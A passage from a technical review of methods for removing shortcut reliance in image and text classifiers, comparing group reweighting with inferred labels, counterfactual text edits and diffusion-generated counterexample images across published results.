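Retraining reduced the reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it. For waterbirds, the keyword "forest" still fit the errors better than the correct predictions after group DRO, though its score fell from 2.27 to 1.97. The score for "seagull", a keyword for misclassified landbirds, fell further, from 3.10 to 1.85.

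### Differences between papers

LADDER has the highest worst-group accuracy of the three on Waterbirds, 91.4%, but this doesn't show that it is the best method, because the papers use different networks and some retrain the whole network while others retrain only the last layer. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, tested group DRO on the same CLIP ResNet-50 as Lee and colleagues but got a different result. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

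| Source | Network | Standard training | Group DRO, true labels | Labels from descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 63.4% | 81.3% | 69.8% (average user) |
| Lee and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 79.5% | 88.5% | 81.8% (a researcher) |
| Kim and colleagues | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ImageNet ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 87.1% | 91.4% |
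| Zhu and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 75.1% | not tested |

Lee and colleagues list two baselines for CLIP ResNet-50, 7.9% from earlier work and 63.4% from their own run. The two differ by more than 55 points, although both train a linear layer on the same frozen network. Against the lower baseline, the average Clarify user's gain would appear to be 62 points instead of 6.

In their own tests, Ghosh and colleagues found that LADDER had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR with true labels on both Waterbirds (91.4% against 88.2%) and CelebA (88.9% against 87.1%). Using better captions, written by GPT-4o instead of the smaller BLIP model, raised LADDER's accuracy slightly, to 93.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA.

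### Medical images

Ghosh and colleagues also corrected classifiers for one set of chest X-rays and two sets of mammograms. Here "worst group" means patients who have the condition but lack the shortcut. In the X-rays, these are patients with pneumothorax but no chest tube, and in the mammograms, patients with cancer or another abnormality but no calcifications.

| Training | NIH chest X-rays | RSNA mammograms | VinDr mammograms |
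|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

The paper describes the VinDr result as a 21.1% improvement over DFR. This is a relative improvement, and the absolute difference is 14.4 percentage points.

Because everyone in these groups is ill, the accuracy is the share of ill patients whom the classifier detects. A classifier could raise it just by diagnosing the disease more often, which would also cause more false alarms among healthy people. Such gains therefore need checking against a measure that doesn't reward extra diagnoses by themselves, such as AUROC. Ghosh and colleagues also use AUROC for medical images. They list a spread of 0.0 over three runs for every figure in the table, which gives little idea of how much the results would vary with other training runs.

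The baseline accuracy for chest X-rays is also unclear. Standard training has an accuracy of 60.3% in the evaluation, but in LADDER's search for failures the classifier was right for only 31% of pneumothorax patients without tubes. The gap may be due to different labels, since the search inferred the presence of tubes from similarity scores, while the evaluation data set has separate tube annotations.

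### ImageNet

Lee and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an ImageNet classifier with the descriptions they had written for 31 classes. In the sliding door class, for example, the original classifier recognized doors inside buildings but missed every door on a car. Retraining raised average accuracy on the harder images in the 31 classes from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered accuracy on all of ImageNet by 0.2 points.

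When the retraining was repeated with the top Bias-to-Text keyword for each class, accuracy on the images the keywords picked out fell from 45.2% to 44.3%, so the wording of the description seems to matter. The comparison is slightly uneven because the keywords picked out easier images, which left less room for improvement.

The gain for Clarify may be partly an artifact. The researchers chose the phrases because the original classifier did badly on the matching validation images, and they measured the retrained classifier on validation images too. A new classifier makes somewhat different mistakes, so it would probably do a little better on images the old one got wrong even if the descriptions were useless. The researchers also used CLIP to identify the harder images, a circularity discussed in a later section. Even if the whole gain is real, the retrained classifier still misclassifies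 more than 70% of the harder images.

### Errors in the inferred labels

Retraining treats the inferred labels as correct, so a small error rate can undo much of the balancing. Suppose a class has 475 images with the usual background and 25 with an unusual one, and the labeling step mislabels 10% of each. On average, the inferred minority group then contains 22.5 images with the unusual background and 47.5 with the usual one, so only 32% of its images are labeled correctly.

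Balancing then gives half the total weight to the inferred minority and half to the inferred majority. In the inferred minority, 68% of the images have the usual background. In the inferred majority, 99.4% do. The share of the weight on images where the background agrees with the label is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{47.5}{70} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{427.5}{430} \approx 0.84.$$

With correct labels, balancing would have reduced the agreement from 95% to 50%, which makes the background useless for predicting the class. At 84%, the background is still a good predictor. The same calculation for other error rates gives these figures:

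| Labels flipped | Real share of the inferred minority | Shortcut's agreement with the label after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% | 58% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 17% | 91% |

Group DRO can do better than fixed balancing because it can give the inferred minority more than half the weight. If it gave that group all the weight, the background would agree with the label 68% of the time at a 10% error rate. The falsely included images also contribute less to the loss while the classifier still gets them right easily. If the real exceptions have a loss of 1.5 and the other images 0.1, the exceptions contribute 88% of the inferred minority's loss, though they are only a third of its images. That share shrinks as the classifier improves on the exceptions.

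Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that retraining can tolerate quite poor group labels. Their method, which doesn't use a description, removes the directions that correspond to the class names from CLIP's image features and trains a classifier on what remains, so that the classifier depends more on the shortcut. It then labels the images this classifier gets wrong as the minority. On Waterbirds, the method found 80.4% of the worst group, but only 44.3% of the images it marked came from that group. Some of the others may have been minority images from the other bird class. A second classifier, trained on these labels with a correction for group size, had a worst-group accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 86.8% using true labels.

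Better labels made a larger difference on CelebA. Zhu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 70.0% when they inferred the groups without removing the class names, 91.1% when they removed them, and 91.5% with true labels. They used the same retraining method each time, so the 21-point difference between the first two results comes from the group labels.

Zhu and colleagues also added errors deliberately and report that worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as the noise was below 10%. This seems to conflict with the worked example because the two define noise differently. In the example, 10% noise means that 10% of the labels change to the wrong value. Zhu and colleagues instead gave a percentage of the images a random group value within their class. With two possible values, about half of those images keep their original label, so 10% noise changes only about 5% of the labels. At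 that rate, half of the inferred minority in the example would be correctly labeled, instead of a third.

Both calculations also assume that errors are randomly distributed across images. CLIP's errors probably follow a pattern, which an overall error rate would not show. For instance, CLIP might mistake reeds at the edge of a pond for a forest and put many similar waterbirds in the wrong group.

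Checking the inferred minority by hand is a safeguard that takes little work. In the worked example, a person would look at 70 images instead of 500 and move the 47 or 48 wrong ones back to the majority. Balancing would then lower the background's agreement with the label to about 50%, even though two or three real exceptions would remain in the majority. Qiao and colleagues use a small set of checked labels in another way, adjusting the weights of examples in a larger unlabeled set so that the retrained last layer does well on every group in the checked set.

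## Generating counterfactual text to remove shortcuts in language classifiers

Reweighting can only emphasize exceptions already in the data, so it helps little when there are very few. With text, a developer can create the missing exceptions by editing existing examples. A counterfactual example is an edited input in which one chosen feature changes and the rest stays the same. Counterfactual data augmentation means training on these examples alongside the originals.

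### Two kinds of edit

Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to label restaurant reviews as positive when they mention ambiance. A core edit changes the reviewer's opinion, and therefore the label, but keeps the mention of ambiance. A shortcut edit adds or removes the mention of ambiance without changing the label.

| Version | Text | Label | Mentions ambiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | We sat by the fire in a candlelit room. The lamb was tender and the waiter was quick. | Positive | Yes |
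| Core edit | We sat by the fire in a candlelit room. The lamb was tough and the waiter was slow. | Negative | Yes |
| Shortcut edit | The lamb was tender and the waiter was quick. | Positive | No |

Suppose the training data has 500 positive reviews, 400 of which mention ambiance, and 500 negative reviews, 100 of which do. A review that mentions ambiance is then positive 80% of the time. Making a core edit of every review adds 400 negative and 100 positive reviews that mention ambiance, and so does making a shortcut edit of every review. Either way, the combined data has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews that mention ambiance, so the mention no longer predicts the label.

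Core edits also balance every other feature the editor leaves unchanged, including shortcuts nobody has noticed. They don't require a failure description, but the editor has to know what determines the label. Shortcut edits break only the described correlation, and the description identifies what to change.

### Edits written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit IMDb movie reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst" scene in a sports movie to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

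The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions.

| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| Linear | Originals and revisions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| BERT | Originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Originals and revisions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

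Linear classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The editors left such words in place, so the words occurred equally often with both labels in the combined original and edited data and lost their influence.

The classifiers' accuracy on revised reviews may come partly from learning the editors' habits, so results on other kinds of text are better evidence. Adding revisions instead of more originals raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. But editing each review took about five minutes, and the study, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

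### Automatic edits

Polyjuice (Wu et al., 2021) generates edits automatically. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 fine-tuned on existing counterfactual data sets, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) uses eight types of Polyjuice edit to augment training data, including negating a sentence, changing a quantity and inserting or deleting words. Polyjuice's edits aren't designed to produce a particular label, so someone still has to label them.

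*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) also automates the labeling. A classifier trained on the original data first finds the words that most affect its prediction, measured by the size of the gradient for each word. The program masks these words, and T5, a text-generating model, fills the gaps to fit a different label. T5's training penalizes reproducing the original words when given the wrong label, because otherwise it can fill the gaps from the surrounding text alone. The program keeps an edit only if the classifier predicts the intended label. Wen and colleagues report better accuracy on data from other sources, comparable to or better than that achieved with human edits.

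The classifier that selects the words and checks the edits may rely on the shortcut. In the restaurant example, it might select "candlelit" as the word to change. It might also reject the most useful edit, the bad meal in a candlelit room, because it still labels that review positive. Wen and colleagues use only examples that the classifier labels correctly, but a classifier that relies on ambiance would still label most positive candlelit reviews correctly. The selected words also only partly matched the words people had marked as reasons for the label (F1 score of 0.46 out of 1). A developer with a failure description can avoid the selection problem by specifying which feature to change or leave alone.

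### Prompting a language model with a named shortcut

A developer can now name the shortcut to a general language model and ask it for the edit. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* for shortcuts that are concepts instead of single words. For example, a model that associates food with positive reviews may apply the association to "Thai steak" even if those words never appeared in its training data.

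Their prompt to ChatGPT contains five texts that mention the concept, five that don't, and a new text without the concept, along with an instruction to insert the concept into the new text while keeping its sentiment. The new texts come from whichever label is too rare among texts that mention the concept. In the restaurant example, the developer would insert ambiance into 300 negative reviews, so that 400 reviews of each label mention it.

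They measured reliance on a concept by comparing its effect on accuracy for the two labels. With $a_{1,c}$ for accuracy on positive texts that contain concept $c$, $a_{1,\neg c}$ for positive texts without it, and $a_{0,c}$ and $a_{0,\neg c}$ for negative texts,

$$\text{bias} = (a_{1,c} - a_{1,\neg c}) - (a_{0,c} - a_{0,\neg c}).$$

Suppose mentioning music raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 90% to 83%. The bias is the difference between these changes, 5 − (−7) = 12 points, although average accuracy falls only one point, to 89%.

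In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues made ambiance a shortcut by removing every negative review that mentioned it from CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. When DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, was trained on the remaining reviews, its bias rose from −0.9 to 7.0 points, and its accuracy on reviews that mention ambiance fell from 75.7% to 66.0%.

They tested corrections only on the original data sets, for concepts that already had a noticeable bias. The table gives the average absolute bias on sentiment data.

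| Correction | DistilBERT, 8 concepts | Llama 2 7B, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Remove examples until labels balance | 3.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Mask the ten words most associated with the concept | 4.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Add generated examples | 2.7 points | 2.9 points |

For DistilBERT, almost half of the improvement from generated examples came from one concept, music in movie reviews, where the bias fell from 12.1 to 4.1 points. The bias for style in shoe reviews fell only from 11.6 to 9.2, and for color it rose from 1.4 to 2.1. For Llama 2, generated examples raised the music bias from 5.4 to 8.0 points. On average, they did about as well as masking ten words. The tables don't show how much results varied across training runs, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

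### Matching texts before editing

A shortcut often comes with other differences that an edit shouldn't copy. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied clinical notes in which the shortcut is the writing style of the doctor or nurse. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn the caregiver's style instead of signs of the condition. Ideally, the training data would include every patient's note as each caregiver would have written it. For $N$ patients and $K$ caregivers, the classifier $h$ would then minimize

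$$\frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell(h(\hat{x}_i(c)), y_i),$$

where $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is patient $i$'s note in the style of caregiver $c$ and $y_i$ is the condition.

A language model that copies a caregiver's style from examples may also copy facts about that caregiver's patients. If the caregiver mostly sees people with high blood pressure and always records it, the model may add false blood pressure readings to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on medications and laboratory results before editing.

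For the main clinical experiments, they edited vector representations instead of words. They started from the vector of an earlier note about patient $i$ and added the change seen in a matched patient $j$ whose discharge summary came from caregiver $c$:

$$\hat{x}_i(c) = x_i^{\text{earlier}} + (x_j - x_j^{\text{earlier}}).$$

The method assumes that similar patients' notes would change in the same way under the same caregiver. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from one Boston hospital and tested them on notes from other institutions. Precision in identifying medical conditions rose by more than 7 percentage points, and recall rose by more than 8. The F1 score for detecting demographic details rose from 66.9 to 71.9, compared with 70.0 for reweighting.

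They also had GPT-4 rewrite restaurant reviews from CEBaB. The shortcut was whether a review mentions food, which they made correlate with the overall rating at 0.72. The classifier was a logistic regression on word counts, trained on 1,000 reviews.

| Method | Added reviews | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, data with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
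| Rewrite in the style of a random review | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewrite in the style of a review with matching ratings | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Match ratings, but choose a review that differs in mentioning food | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last method also added more than twice as many reviews as the others, so part of its advantage may come from quantity. But quantity alone isn't enough, since adding 1,000 rewrites in the style of random reviews lowered accuracy. The paper's example prompt has GPT-4 give a review the same scores as the comparison review but includes no instruction to add or remove mentions of food, so the rewrites may have changed more than the shortcut.

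Feder and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error of a classifier trained on edited data, tested where the shortcut and label are independent. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d(\hat{P}_c, P_c) + \lambda.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on the augmented training data, $d(\hat{P}_c, P_c)$ is the distance between the edited texts and the texts caregiver $c$ would have written, and $\lambda$ is a remainder that depends on the quality of the edits. Collecting more original texts shrinks the second term but not the third. The corresponding bound for reweighting has no such term, but it gets worse as the shortcut and label become more strongly related.

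Simulations were consistent with this. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, edits that on average moved the shortcut only a fifth of the way to its new value did better than reweighting. With enough data, reweighting did better. Imperfect edits are most useful when few real examples break the correlation.

### Negative results

The evidence is much less favorable for natural language inference, the task of labeling pairs of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, as in MNLI. Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit pairs from SNLI, a standard data set for the task, so that each of the other two labels applied. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the resulting 8,300 examples and on random SNLI samples of the same size. They tested it on MNLI, whose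 sentences come from more varied sources.

Training on the edited data gave better accuracy on MNLI than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but adding ordinary examples helped just as much. Most results on sets of specially difficult examples were also similar for edited and ordinary data. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves its meaning unchanged. On that test, training on edited data was worse than training on ordinary SNLI or even on the 1,700 originals alone.

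Part of the explanation may be that edited sentences repeat much of the original. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary SNLI data of the same size. Huang and colleagues conclude that if editing takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still recommend edited examples for testing models. This use extends to tests that users write with a language model.

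Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how core edits can do harm. Suppose food and service quality both determine a review's sentiment, but editors only ever change the description of the food. Good service then appears equally often with positive and negative labels, as do mentions of ambiance, so the model learns to ignore both.

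They show this in a linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let a core feature $x$ have mean $y\mu$. The average of $yx$ is $\mu$ in the original data. If an edit flips the label but leaves $x$ unchanged, the average is $-\mu$ in the edited data. The average over the combined data is then zero, so the model gives $x$ no weight. When the core features and the shortcut are equally strong, editing does worse than no augmentation if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by squared mean.

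To check this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. Each training set had 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, and the baseline used the same amount of ordinary SNLI data.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
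| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Models trained on inserted words did best on insertions but lost 7 points on replaced words and 14 on negation. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because phrase replacement covers more kinds of change.

Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. SNLI hypotheses that contain "not" or "no" are usually contradictions, and the edits made this pattern stronger. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6% on the test that adds the phrase "false is not true", and from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction. The edits also made high word overlap between the two sentences a stronger sign that one follows from the other.

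These results are for core edits. Shortcut edits keep the core features paired with the label, so they don't make an unedited core feature look irrelevant. The negative results are therefore weaker evidence against edits based on a description of the shortcut, although neither study tested such edits directly.

### More varied edits

Joshi and He also found that including more types of edit raised accuracy on MNLI when the training set was kept at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits of the existing types helped less, and the advantage of edited data over ordinary SNLI data disappeared beyond about 2,000 examples. With all edit types included, edited data gave BERT a negligible advantage on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, did worse with it (70.0% against 73.8%).

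Generators can supply some of this variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allows larger edits, so that the new review reads naturally while staying similar to the original. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings worked better than training on human-written edits. *PairCFR* (2024) changes the training method instead, using contrastive learning on pairs of original and edited texts, which moves the vectors of similar examples closer together and pushes those of dissimilar examples apart.

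### Faulty edits

An automatic core edit may fail to flip the label. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "an interesting and important film". Replacing only "interesting" with "boring" makes the review contradictory, yet a program might label it negative. The paper's method searches for the groups of up to three words that most change a classifier's prediction and replaces each whole group with antonyms. Like AutoCAD, it depends on a classifier that may have learned the shortcut.

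People can check the labels directly. Three workers judged each pair of SNLI edits, and Kaushik and colleagues settled disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data because some edits were missing or invalid. Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to label whether a text contains the described shortcut, running it twice and keeping only the labels on which both runs agreed. ChatGPT matched human labels 90.4% of the time when judging whether restaurant reviews mentioned service. They labeled only original texts this way, but a developer could run the same check on edits.

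Checking the label and the shortcut separately can still miss unintended changes. In an example from Feder and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrites an invented discharge summary in another doctor's style. The original describes a man with pneumonia and a history of high blood pressure, but the rewrite omits the high blood pressure. The edit is acceptable for a classifier that detects pneumonia, but for one that detects high blood pressure, it removes the core feature and keeps the label.

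Matton and colleagues (2026) correct a model's predictions without retraining by averaging them over edited texts. A valid edit must give the shortcut the requested value, leave the content relevant to the label unchanged, and produce text that resembles the training data. They prompt a language model to change only the parts of a text that express the shortcut. They then measure how far a model's prediction moves after such an edit, and compare their corrected predictions with those of models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut is balanced. They also check whether a language model consistently assigns higher probability to edits toward one shortcut value, which can happen if those edits are shorter or more fluent.

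Generators leave their own traces in the text they produce. Some are easy to remove, such as the words "BLANK" and "EMPTY" that *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports in Polyjuice's output, but others are harder to see. Even human editors leave traces. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could distinguish human-revised movie reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

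Such traces are especially risky when all the edits have the same label. If ChatGPT adds ambiance to 300 negative reviews, a classifier could learn that ambiance means a negative review when the text sounds like ChatGPT and a positive one otherwise. It would then classify the augmented data correctly but still use the shortcut on reviews written by people. To reduce this risk, a developer can also have ChatGPT rewrite 300 positive reviews that mention ambiance, keeping the mention and the label, and replace the originals with the rewrites. ChatGPT's style then appears equally often with both labels.

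## Generating counterexample images from descriptions

Removing the water from a photograph is harder than deleting a mention of ambiance from a review, so for images, developers use text-to-image models, which generate pictures from prompts. If a classifier "fails on waterbirds in forests", the developer writes a prompt for that rare combination, such as "a photo of a waterbird in a forest", and generates several hundred images. The developer discards any that don't show a waterbird, then retrains the classifier on the real and synthetic images together.

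The developer can generate each image from the prompt alone or edit an existing training photograph. Both methods usually rely on a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text. Img2Img edits a real photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise under a new prompt. Adding more noise allows a larger change of background but is more likely to alter the bird too. InstructPix2Pix edits images by following instructions such as "put the animals in the forest".

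Generated images can also show whether a description is worth acting on. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, generated pictures of flies, captioned the ones that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and added the captions to the prompt. Adding "it is on a flower" raised the failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11% and the share of flies mistaken for bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%. Real photographs from an image search caused similar errors.

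### ALIA

Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, combined all the steps in ALIA. A captioning model describes every training image, and GPT-4 condenses 200 of the captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings that don't mention the class. For Waterbirds, the descriptions included "in a bamboo forest with a green background" and "swimming in a lake with mountains in the background". ALIA then edits the training photographs to match the settings and applies two filters.

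The first filter uses CLIP to remove images that fit "a photo of a scene" or another generic text better than "a photo of a bird". The second uses a classifier $f$ trained on the original data. For each class $c$, ALIA computes $t_c$, the average confidence that $f$ gives to the correct label on training images of that class. It discards an edited image $x'$ with predicted class $\hat{y}$ if

$$\text{confidence}(f(x'), \hat{y}) \ge t_{\hat{y}}.$$

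A confident correct prediction suggests that the edit changed too little, and a confident wrong one suggests that it damaged the bird.

As with AutoCAD's check on edited text, a classifier that relies on the shortcut can reject the most useful edits. If the classifier labels a gull in a forest as a landbird with confidence 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, ALIA discards the image. On Waterbirds, the two filters together raised accuracy only from 70.2% to 71.4%, and the second figure has a spread of 1.9 points over three runs.

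For two data sets, the table compares adding ALIA's images with adding the same number of other images. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another, and RandAugment applies random changes such as rotations and color shifts.

| Training data | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 67.5% | 69.2% |
| With CutMix | 77.6% | 69.2% |
| With RandAugment | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| With images generated from text alone | 75.6% | 70.6% |
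| With ALIA edits | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| With more real images | 74.1% | 73.8% |

iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, with test images from new locations. ALIA did better than real photographs there, but its descriptions came from empty scenes at the test locations, while the extra real photographs came from other places. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species, RandAugment did slightly better than ALIA without needing an image generator.

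The Waterbirds experiment is closest to correcting a described shortcut. Dunlap and colleagues trained on 1,139 images in which every bird had its usual background. Adding 839 ALIA edits gave an accuracy, averaged over the two classes, of 71.4% on a test set where both backgrounds were equally common, about 7 points above the other augmentation methods. Adding 839 real photographs of birds on unusual backgrounds instead gave higher accuracy.

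ALIA's prompts also beat a "user prompt", which reached 63.6%, but that prompt asked only for a bird "in nature". Because it didn't describe a failure, the comparison is weak evidence of how well a failure description would work. ALIA doesn't target particular combinations of class and setting, so some of its edits put waterbirds on water again. Dunlap and colleagues suggest targeting underrepresented combinations in future work, and a description such as "waterbirds in forests" already identifies one. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* criticizes ALIA for ignoring the classifier's errors and never revising its prompts based on the generated images. Its own method uses the errors and revises its prompts based on the images, and the paper reports better accuracy from less data.

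ALIA's results have also changed since the first experiments. In their code repository, Dunlap and colleagues disclosed a bug in how they saved models. When they reran the experiments, conventional augmentation overtook ALIA on CUB, and images generated from text alone beat it on an aircraft data set. They later replaced the aircraft data set with Waterbirds, which they say they subsampled to exaggerate the gains from real data.

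Adding more synthetic images can lower accuracy. On CUB, adding ALIA's edited images improved accuracy up to about 1,000 images, or 20% of the training set, after which accuracy declined. Images generated from text alone lowered accuracy almost from the start.

### Training sets with no exceptions

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) also works with training sets that contain no exceptions. A vision-language model lists keywords for each image. For each class, the method then selects the keyword that most reduces uncertainty about the class, considering only keywords that are more common in that class than in other classes. On Waterbirds, it selected "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds.

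An editor then makes the two edits described earlier for text. A shortcut edit moves a waterbird from water to a forest, and a core edit turns the waterbird into a landbird and keeps the water. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, averaged over usual and unusual backgrounds.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 58.4% |
| Original images and images generated from text | 62.0% |
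| SelecMix, which blends training images | 69.4% |
| Original images and shortcut edits | 66.9% |
| Original images and core edits | 72.0% |
| Original images and both kinds of edit | 74.9% |
| Random sample of the last set, same size as the original | 74.1% |

The last row shows that the gain did not come mainly from having more images. Editing also worked much better than generating, probably because edits keep details that captions leave out, such as pose and camera angle. The gain over SelecMix, which uses no description, is only 5.5 points.

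*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a different control. In its method, a person or program chooses which generated images to train on, while in the control the choice is random. Both versions train on generated images, so any gain over the control must come from how the images are chosen.

### Selecting real images instead

HiBug2 corrects a classifier with real images. Chen and colleagues label a pool of unused images with the same attributes they used to find the failures, then expand the training data with those that match the lowest-accuracy groups. They compare this with adding the same number of randomly chosen images.

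| Task | Images added | Original model | Random images | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 500 | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Locating body joints | 1,240 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects | 500 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

The figures are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other tasks. In classification, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, while in object detection nearly all of the gain comes from selecting the images. Using real images avoids editing errors, but the pool must already contain the rare cases.

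### Edits that change the object

Changing the background often changes the rest of the image too, which should stay the same. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier was right on only 2% of them. But almost all the plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them.

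Vendrow and colleagues then gave Stable Diffusion a new word for each ImageNet class. They kept the model's weights fixed and fitted the word's vector to the class's training images. Prompts containing the new word for plates produced more typical plates. The classifier was right on 90% of the plain images, 75% of those showing plates in the grass and 6% of those showing empty plates. Photographs of a real plate confirmed that emptiness was the problem. The researchers used the generated images only to diagnose failures and left retraining to future work. A developer who had retrained on the first set of images might have fixed the failure on empty plates while believing that the problem was grass.

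*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) also generates test images without retraining on them. A language model changes one part of an image's caption, such as the background or an adjective, and an editor changes the image to match. The test used 750 ImageNet photographs from 15 classes and 781 edited versions of them. A ResNet-50 classified 79.9% of the originals correctly and 74.0% of the edited images. When the editor redrew the originals without changing the caption, accuracy was still 79.9%, so redrawing alone did not cause the drop.

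Some of the drop may come from wrong labels. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited images and judged that the original label still fit 95% of the time. If the classifier would otherwise have been right on about 80% of the remaining 5%, these images could explain up to 4 of the 5.9 points. In one case, changing a typewriter to a stapler removed the space bar, which was the labeled object. In another, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender. A classifier trained on such images learns from wrong labels.

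Newer editors still make unrequested changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested several, including FLUX.2-dev, and found that editing lightened skin in 72–75% of portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people. A developer who edits hair color to correct a CelebA classifier could therefore introduce a new correlation between hair color and skin tone. Describing the person's appearance in the prompt reduced changes in apparent race in FLUX.2-dev, most of all for Black people.

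*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) instead separates the object from its surroundings and combines it with elements from images of other classes. It then discards poor results based on the original classifier's predictions and the image regions that influenced them. Like ALIA's second filter, this check depends on a classifier that has learned the shortcut.

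### Generators that share the shortcut

Image generators also learn from photographs in which waterbirds usually appear on water. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that Stable Diffusion 1.4 often drew water when asked for a waterbird on land.

In the set of 1,000 bird photographs, 475 waterbirds are on water and 25 on land, so 450 new images of waterbirds on land would balance the class. If the generator mistakenly puts water in 40% of the new images, the class ends up with 655 birds on water and 295 on land. Water then appears in 69% of waterbird images instead of 50%.

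Newer generators have the same problem. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) finds that diffusion models often fail when a prompt contradicts correlations in their training data. *DCR* (2026) reports that models asked for combinations such as "a snowy beach with waves" often draw only the more common environment. Filtering can remove the failures but may leave few images. Vendrow and colleagues kept 93% of images from plain prompts, 67% of images set in a forest and 30% of images that had to include a person.

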